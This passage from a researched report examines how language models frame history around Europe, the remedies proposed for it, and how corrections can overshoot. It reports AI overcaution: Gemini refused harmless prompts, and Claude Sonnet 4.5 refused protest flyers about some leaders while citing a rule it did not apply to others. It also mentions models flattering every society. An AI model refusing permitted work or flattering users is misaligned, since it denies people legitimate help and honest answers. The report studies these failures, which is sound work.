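GPT-4o's ordinary answers scored 13%. A system prompt asking for several worldviews raised this to 26%, and using agents to represent different cultures, with another agent to combine their contributions, raised it to 94%. The method almost guarantees the last figure, because an answer combined from one agent per culture will refer to each culture. Evenness is also a poor target for many historical questions. An explanation of Inca roads, for example, should not contain equal numbers of Inca, Islamic and Western references. The score also does not measure how a reference is used, so an answer that mentioned seven civilisations to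 rank them below Europe could still score highly.

### Retrieving other sources

A system with retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. For questions about West Africa, a developer could fill the collection with work by West African historians. Experts would have to spend time selecting and maintaining the collection, and every answer would need a search and a longer prompt.

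Only Wan and colleagues have tested retrieval on something close to framing, and their attempt, which used Wikipedia and Reddit, was unsuccessful. The result does not rule out a benefit for history, because neither source is regional scholarship and the scripts were more about viewpoint than knowledge. Retrieval seems most likely to help when a model lacks information, for example when it can name medieval Bologna's jurists but not Cairo's.

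A poor collection of sources can make answers worse, because models tend to follow sources that appear authoritative, as the experiments on false customs showed. Colonial handbooks are out of copyright and easy to collect, while many recent monographs are still in copyright and harder to collect. A developer should therefore record the date and origin of each document, and tell the model to attribute judgements to their sources instead of adopting them.

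### Training on the more consistent language

A model may include information in one language that it omits in another, as when it credits Popov with inventing radio mainly in its Russian answers. Switching languages to take advantage of this difference is unreliable. When Tan and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese, 38% to 48% of answers from the three methods without cultural roles leaned East Asian, and 8% to 14% still leaned Western.

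Soegeng and colleagues use the differences between languages to fine-tune the model. They generate questions about a culture in English and in its main local language, and sample several answers in each. For N answers in one language, consistency is the average similarity over all pairs:

C = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of two answers. The language with the higher C counts as the stronger one. Its most typical answer is machine-translated into the other language and becomes the reference answer there. The model then critiques its own weaker answer by comparing it with the reference, and trains on the result.

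With about 5,000 such examples and 1,700 general ones, Llama 3.1 8B's score on everyday-knowledge questions in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. Picking the model answer at random instead of by consistency raised the score to only 55.9%. The average for questions in local languages hardly changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%. Spanish improved a great deal, but Hausa fell from 24.6% to 21.3% and Amharic from 4.2% to 1.7%. The method needs no human labels, but it helped least in the languages with the least data.

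Consistency is a doubtful guide to framing, because a model can be consistently Eurocentric. Suppose a model always answers in English that civilisation requires writing, but its answers in Swahili vary. English would count as the stronger language, and the training would copy its criterion into Swahili. When a user asks a question, a developer could instead have the model answer in several languages and show where the answers differ. This would take several model calls and some translation, and Soegeng and colleagues did not test it.

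### Separate goals for prompts with and without a culture

Lee and colleagues object to training a model to treat all cultures alike in every context. The model should favour *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, over espresso in a sentence about a Korean dessert drink, but favour neither in a sentence about someone drinking alone at home. Their method, CoCoA, trains a model on the same two items in both kinds of sentence, so the model cannot meet both goals by always favouring the same item.

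The method first gives item e a score after context c:

s(e | c) = log P(e | c) − α log P₀(e)

P(e | c) is the probability of the item in that context, and P₀(e) is the probability that the original model gave it with no context at all. Subtracting the second term stops common words from winning just because they are common, and α sets how much to subtract. Training then reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

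L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃

L₁ = −log σ((s_local − s_Western) / τ), in sentences that name a culture

L₂ = (Δ / κ)², in sentences that do not

L₃ = ((Δ − Δ₀) / λ)², also in sentences that do not

Δ is the local item's score minus the Western item's, and Δ₀ is the same gap in the original model. The function σ again converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ, κ and λ are constants. The first loss is lower when the model scores the local item higher than the Western one in sentences that call for the local item. If τ is 1 and *sikhye* scores one point below espresso, L₁ is 1.31, and if it scores one point above, L₁ is 0.31. The second loss pulls the two scores together when the sentence doesn't indicate a culture, and the third discourages large changes from the original model in such sentences. Lee and colleagues also adjust the training steps when the goals conflict, but a plain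 weighted sum worked about as well.

For Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese, Hindi and Arabic, the table gives the average percentage of comparisons in which the model preferred the Western item. The ideal is 0 when the sentence names a culture and 50 when it does not.

| Model | Culture named, before | Culture named, after | No culture, before | No culture, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 | 48.2 |
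| Mistral 7B | 42.6 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.1 | 17.7 | 42.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 31.7 | 44.7 | 45.6 |

Across all ten language settings, the figure for sentences that name a culture fell from 43 to 24. An older method that edits a model to treat groups equally shows why the separate goals matter. In the Korean setting, it made Llama favour Korean items whether or not Korea was relevant. Llama's preference for Western items fell from 47.0 to 20.8 in sentences that called for Korean ones, but also from 49.4 to 21.8 in sentences that did not.

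CoCoA adds no computation when the model answers, but each language needs its own training run, and seven of the 40 model-language combinations needed their weights adjusted by hand. A single set of changes trained on all ten languages did nearly as well when a sentence named a culture, but leaned slightly towards Western items (56.2) when none was named.

All of this concerns names, foods, places and similar items in short sentences. To apply the method to framing, a developer would have to replace the items with whole answers. For a question about law in the Kingdom of Kongo, the preferred answer might describe how people there settled disputes, and the rejected one might list the European institutions they lacked. The goal for questions that name no society would need more thought. Equal treatment makes sense for two drinks, but a world history that took half its examples from Europe would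 still centre on Europe.

### Steering towards a culture

Developers can also change a model's activations while it writes. Where earlier experiments added a fixed direction, Dai and colleagues' CultureSteer learns a separate transformation for each culture:

h′ = h + ε h W_c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the text, W_c is a matrix of learned weights for culture c, and ε is a constant set at 0.001. The researchers trained the weights as part of fine-tuning on the words that people in the United States, Britain, Oceania and China associate with 881 common cues. They kept 30% of the cues for testing. Collecting such data takes a lot of effort, as the English set alone came from more than 90,000 people.

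| Model and responses | Original | Fine-tuned without steering | CultureSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, American | 42.5 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 24.0 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, American | 35.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese | 24.1 | 44.3 | 58.8 |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, and steering added much only for Qwen on Chinese responses. Dai and colleagues conclude that their method mitigates cultural bias. Llama did get better at imitating every group, but it improved more for Americans, and the gap between its American and Chinese scores grew from 18.5 to 46.6 points.

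In the researchers' other tests, Llama's score for China rose from 49.1 to 53.1 on survey questions and from 41.7 to 47.9 on everyday knowledge. Some of the cues were words about law and religion, such as "court" and "heaven", but a model can learn what people associate with a court and still treat courts as the test of a civilised society. Three of the four cultures are English-speaking, so the method covers few of the societies that Eurocentric answers leave out.

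### Models built for a region

The most expensive remedy is to build a model for one country or language. Tao and colleagues mention AI Sweden's Swedish version of GPT and a Japanese government project to develop an equivalent of ChatGPT, but note that few organisations can afford even to fine-tune a model on local data. Bhandari describes a partial shortcut, a set of 430,000 machine-written instructions covering 11 cultural subjects, including history and religion. Fine-tuning on this set consistently improved models' cultural knowledge.

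Developing a model locally does not guarantee that it will have local defaults, as the results for Chinese models in the value surveys and the jurisdiction audit show. Researchers tested these general-purpose models mostly in English, so the results are not a fair test of models built for local users. But they do show that knowing where a model was developed is a poor substitute for auditing it.

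A regional model can also replace one centre with another. A model that described every neighbour by how much it differed from imperial China would no longer be Eurocentric, but it would be no fairer to Vietnam. Regions also have internal disputes. One Arabic safety test that Bhandari summarises scores answers from both a government's and an opposition's point of view, because the two can differ on what counts as a sensitive answer. A state-funded model might well reflect only the government's view.

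### One question, before and after

The following example is invented, including both answers, and shows how to score a remedy. It is not evidence that the remedies work. A user asks, "Which societies were civilised in 1500?" A Eurocentric answer might read:

> The most civilised societies of 1500 were in Western Europe, which had universities, written law and the printing press. China and the Ottoman Empire came close, with bureaucracies comparable to Europe's. The Incas built impressive roads but had no alphabet or iron. Much of Africa, which Portuguese sailors were then discovering, was still tribal.

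The developer now applies two remedies. An instruction tells the model to state its criteria first, to choose ones that a society could meet without resembling Europe, and to apply them to Europe too. Retrieval adds passages by historians of Africa, Asia and the Americas. The new answer might read:

> It depends on what "civilised" means, and Europeans later used the word to rank other peoples. If the word means having accepted ways to settle disputes and store food against a bad harvest, many societies qualify. Ming China had a written code and public granaries. Inca officials kept accounts on knotted cords and filled storehouses along their roads. Songhay's ruler appointed judges in the towns of the Niger. Venice had courts and state granaries. In Kongo, which Portuguese sailors discovered in the 1480s, the king appointed provincial governors.

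| Feature | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| European case where the question names no place | Yes: Europe comes first and sets the pattern | No: Venice is one example among five |
| European institution as the test | Yes: universities, the alphabet | No |
| Ranking by closeness to Europe | Yes: "came close", "comparable to Europe's" | No |
| Colonial judgement in the narrator's voice | Yes: "discovering", "still tribal" | Yes: "discovered" |
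| Omission of relevant thinkers or precedents | Yes: Songhay and Kongo, among others | Partly: no non-European idea of civilisation |

The instruction about criteria removed the European tests and the ranking, and retrieval supplied most of the new examples. Neither remedy addressed the narrator's voice, so "discovered" remained in the answer. Changing it to "reached" would fix this. The fifth feature is only partly fixed because the answer discusses what "civilisation" means without using Ibn Khaldun's theory of civilisation, written more than a century before 1500.

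The second answer has a new fault because it doesn't describe how people in Kongo settled disputes or stored food, and so doesn't apply its own criteria there. Its examples are also all states, although small communities without a king can meet both criteria. A reader who checked only the five features would miss both faults.

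## Checking that a correction has not caused new errors

As the example about 1500 showed, a correction can introduce errors that the five features do not cover. A developer who corrects a model therefore needs a second set of tests for overcorrection, which replaces one distortion with another.

### Google's images of the past

The best-known overcorrection came in February 2024, when users who asked Google's Gemini for a German soldier in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in wartime German uniform. Requests for an American senator of the 1800s produced Black and Native American women, although no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It began to restore the feature that August, with a newer image model.

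Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive who explained the failure, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. That makes sense for a request for a picture of someone walking a dog, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range would be wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

Gemini's pictures of a mixed Senate show how a well-meant correction can hide the history it should bring out, in this case that the real Senate excluded women and nearly everyone who was not white. CoCoA addresses the same problem by setting separate training goals for sentences that name a culture and sentences that do not. We can learn little from the Gemini case about how the model wrote about civilisation, because the case concerned who appears in a picture.

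### Models that did not favour the West

A correction can also overshoot because the developer has misjudged the direction of the model's bias. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) worked out GPT-4o's trade-offs between lives and found that it seemed to value American lives less than others.

1. They made the model choose between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries from a terminal illness. They presented the options in both orders.
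2. From many such choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it.
3. For each country, they fitted a curve U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants.
4. They calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another.

GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

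The order of countries is more reliable than the ratios. If two countries have the same a, setting their utilities equal gives

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

With a = 1, reducing the gap between the two values of b from 2.3 to 0.7 lowers the ratio from ten lives for one to two for one. A modest change in the model's choices can therefore change the reported ratio a great deal.

The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without stating that the people in the other option would die, so a model could treat it as a question about which piece of news is better. When an independent critic reran the experiment with the deaths stated explicitly, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The study's lead author has also said that the rates move much closer to one for one when models reason before choosing.

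This ranking disappeared when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, though they did not repeat the original method exactly, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities. Neutral answers are common in other models too. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended, 48% to 100% of their stated preferences were neutral.

Later work found a similar order in another model but little sign that it affects behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), DeepSeek's three most preferred outcomes for countries were saving lives in Kenya, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its most preferred outcome for religions was saving Christians, so it did not simply disfavour everything associated with the West. Across 8,400 comparisons, models did not produce better work when a preferred outcome was at stake.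 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions cover which countries the models trust and whose growing influence they would welcome, so it does not update the result about lives.

None of these experiments tests ideas of civilisation. A colonial official could want to save people from famine and still consider them uncivilised. A model could likewise prefer to save Nigerian lives and still write that Nigeria had no history before the British arrived. The results do show that a developer should measure which way a model leans on each kind of question before trying to correct it.

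### New prompts

The first check after a correction uses new prompts, which should differ in task as well as wording from those used to develop the correction. Otherwise a developer could miss that the model has learned the correction by rote and mentions Kongo and Songhay in every answer about the past, even when they are irrelevant.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' choices between countries depend on the task. Five models compared pairs drawn from 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. The models answered each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

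Switching from one task to another significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the one model also tested with paraphrases, rewording changed the choices in 10% of comparisons and switching tasks changed them in 37%.

On subjective questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3 30B leaned towards the Global South. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned more towards the Global North when they answered the bare question and more towards the Global South when they wrote a video script. A developer who tests only bare questions may therefore overestimate the northern lean, and a correction based on that estimate could push video scripts too far towards the Global South.

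The exchange rates between outcomes also depended on the task. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread is noise, because the highest of five uncertain estimates would exceed the lowest even if the true rates were equal. On average, the rates from two tasks differed by a factor of about 1.55.

### Factual accuracy

The second check tests whether the model denies or hides measured differences. It might reply that every society values health in its own way when asked which of two countries has the higher life expectancy. It might also claim that the Inca had an alphabet, or that no country industrialised first. The questions should include facts on which Europe led and facts on which it trailed, such as Beijing having more people than Paris in 1500. Otherwise a model could pass by always favouring one side.

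Equal treatment is the wrong target when the facts about countries differ. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) addresses this by asking models which of two permanent members of the United Nations Security Council is less cooperative. It ranks the five members by how often a model picks them, then compares each rank with the country's rank in a stated baseline. Under this method, a model that treated all five alike could count as biased if one of them had obstructed the Council more. Choosing a baseline is easy for life expectancy but much harder for cooperation.

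The language of a question can also make an answer vaguer. In an Associated Press report, Tang (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China generally does not count as one, but in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. A correction that tells a model to question its criteria could lead it to give the vaguer answer in every language.

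Small losses of accuracy are easy to miss. In an invented test of 200 factual questions, a model gets 180 right before a correction and 172 after it, having lost 14 correct answers and gained 6. The change is −4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(14 + 6 − 8²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −8.3 to +0.3 points. Since this includes zero, the developer might report no significant loss, but the data are equally compatible with a loss of 8 points. It is better to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then ask enough questions to rule out a larger one.

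### Stereotypes and flattery

Telling a model to respect local culture can make it describe people as more traditional than they are. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 answers to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. The three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were generally too individualist, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan they were not individualist enough, because they reproduced traditional stereotypes instead of the values that Japanese people now report. Telling the models to be less individualist everywhere would probably improve the answers for Nigeria but make those for Japan worse.

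Averages can hide new errors in individual countries. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model at simulating people's values, but its accuracy still varied relatively widely between countries. Developers should therefore report the result for the country where the model does worst, as well as the average. They should also check prompts that give the model a national role, since the "Chinese patriot" prompts made answers more one-sided.

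A model that has stopped ranking societies may make the less obvious error of calling all of them vibrant and sophisticated. To test for this, an auditor could remove the societies' names from ten descriptions and ask historians to match each description to its society. If they cannot, the descriptions contain little except praise.

### Refusals

A model can reasonably decline to answer "Which people was superior in 1100?" because the question doesn't specify a measurable quality. But "Did Song China produce more iron than medieval England?" has at least a rough answer, and a reply that societies cannot be compared would fail the user. An auditor should ask both kinds of question and report the rates of needless refusals and unjustified rankings separately.

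Refusals can also vary by country. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models with seven prompts about leaders and governments in ten places. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers the 13,524 answers. Two prompts asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests for Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising them, and 14% for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

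The gap depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive group and 16% about the other group. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. Claude always wrote a flyer against Donald Trump or Charles III when asked, but never one against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. It sometimes justified a refusal by citing a rule against targeting any political leader, though it had not applied that rule to Trump or Charles.

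The models in Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) seem to have avoided politically sensitive targets more than they favoured non-Western ones. The article presents the result as a contrast between the West and autocrats, but Japan and Taiwan are not Western, and Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten despite its free press.

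The models' answers support this interpretation. When models answered rather than refused, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but often because protesters would be in danger.

The study contains no questions about history or what makes a society civilised. A model could refuse to mock the Thai king and still say that Siam was backward until it adopted European law.

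### The same questions about other empires

The last check is to ask the model matching questions about European and non-European empires. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* describes a method that an auditor could adapt from American politics. Researchers gave models structurally identical prompts on left-wing and right-wing topics, then scored whether the answers were equally helpful and similar in tone.

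| European empire | Non-European empire | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| How did French rule change West Africa? | How did Japanese rule change Taiwan? | The model attributes the "civilising mission" to French officials, but writes in its own voice that Japan civilised Taiwan |
| What role did slavery play in Portuguese Brazil? | What role did slavery play in Omani Zanzibar? | The model condemns the first and describes the second as a local custom |
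| How did Spain conquer the Aztecs? | How did the Qing empire conquer the Dzungars? | The model describes mass death in the first answer and "unification" in the second |

Answers about different empires don't need the same tone, because the empires did different things. Readers should first check each answer against the historical record, then check whether the model uses similar words for similar acts.

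After a correction, the error to check for is excusing abuses as culture. A good answer can explain what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, but it should also mention the victims, many of whom were captives. The opposite error is using the sacrifices to justify the Spanish conquest. The model can judge present-day abuses by human rights charters that non-European governments have adopted, since these standards are not simply European.

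### The US order on "woke" AI

US government policy began to address overcorrection on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order cites images like Gemini's, in which a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the main target was diversity, equity and inclusion.

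*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), a White House budget office memo dated 11 December, sets out how agencies should comply. It requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", as quoted by GovExec (2025), and to acknowledge uncertainty. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert lists the memo as in force. National security systems are exempt.

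Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments in July 2026 on a broader measure. The proposed policy statement concerns companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions.

A requirement for historical accuracy does not prevent adding accurate material about Songhay or Kongo. A requirement for neutrality is harder to apply to framing. Officials might disagree, for example, about whether "what France called its civilising mission" is a careful attribution or a political comment.

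### What developers' own rules require

Developers' published rules for model behaviour treat neutrality in different ways. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to describe significant views fairly, give more attention to those with better support, and state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When the user's location is clear, models should respect local standards for public discussion without changing the facts. When nothing indicates a language or place, OpenAI wants them to include a global audience but default to American English and an American cultural context, although many audits count an American default as a fault.

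Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for neutral wording and balanced information on contested questions, but plain statements where the evidence is clear. It also warns against flattening the world's diversity. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app call for a range of views when users ask for an opinion without stating their own. The Oversight Board quotes xAI's aim to "maximize" the user's control.

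None of these rules seems to specifically address comparisons between past societies. A rule about neutral wording should cover "pacified" and "civilising mission", but only if the model recognises those terms as loaded. Written rules also don't guarantee consistent behaviour. Anthropic has said it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the largest gaps in the test of protest flyers.

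### The dispute over correcting models

Critics of colonial assumptions argue that leaving a model uncorrected is also a choice. When a question names no place, an uncorrected model will usually draw its answer from the societies that produced most of its text. Building the model in another country does not solve this. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models' answers to moral questions were still closer to those of American participants than to those of Chinese participants. Hannah Waight, a sociologist who worked on the *Nature* study, told Tang that institutions and power have already shaped the information AI learns from. She was discussing government influence on the media, but her point applies equally to colonial archives.

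Opponents reply that the people who correct a model have an ideology too, and that users cannot see it. The executive order quoted by MeriTalk blames diversity principles for "the suppression or distortion of factual information". Pirate Wires, an American commentary site, uses the study of trade-offs between lives to argue that a model's hidden preferences should worry its users. Gemini's images of soldiers are stronger evidence because they were plainly false. The correction behind them was also American-centric, since it applied present-day American ideas of diversity to wartime Germany.

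This objection is strong against hidden retraining that changes which societies a model praises. It is much weaker against attributing a phrase to the French officials who used it, or stating the criteria for a comparison, because both give readers more information and leave them free to disagree. The two sides would still differ over how much of a short world history should be about Europe, and no test of a model can settle that. Dividing the space by population would give Europe a small part, while dividing it by influence on today's states might give it far more.
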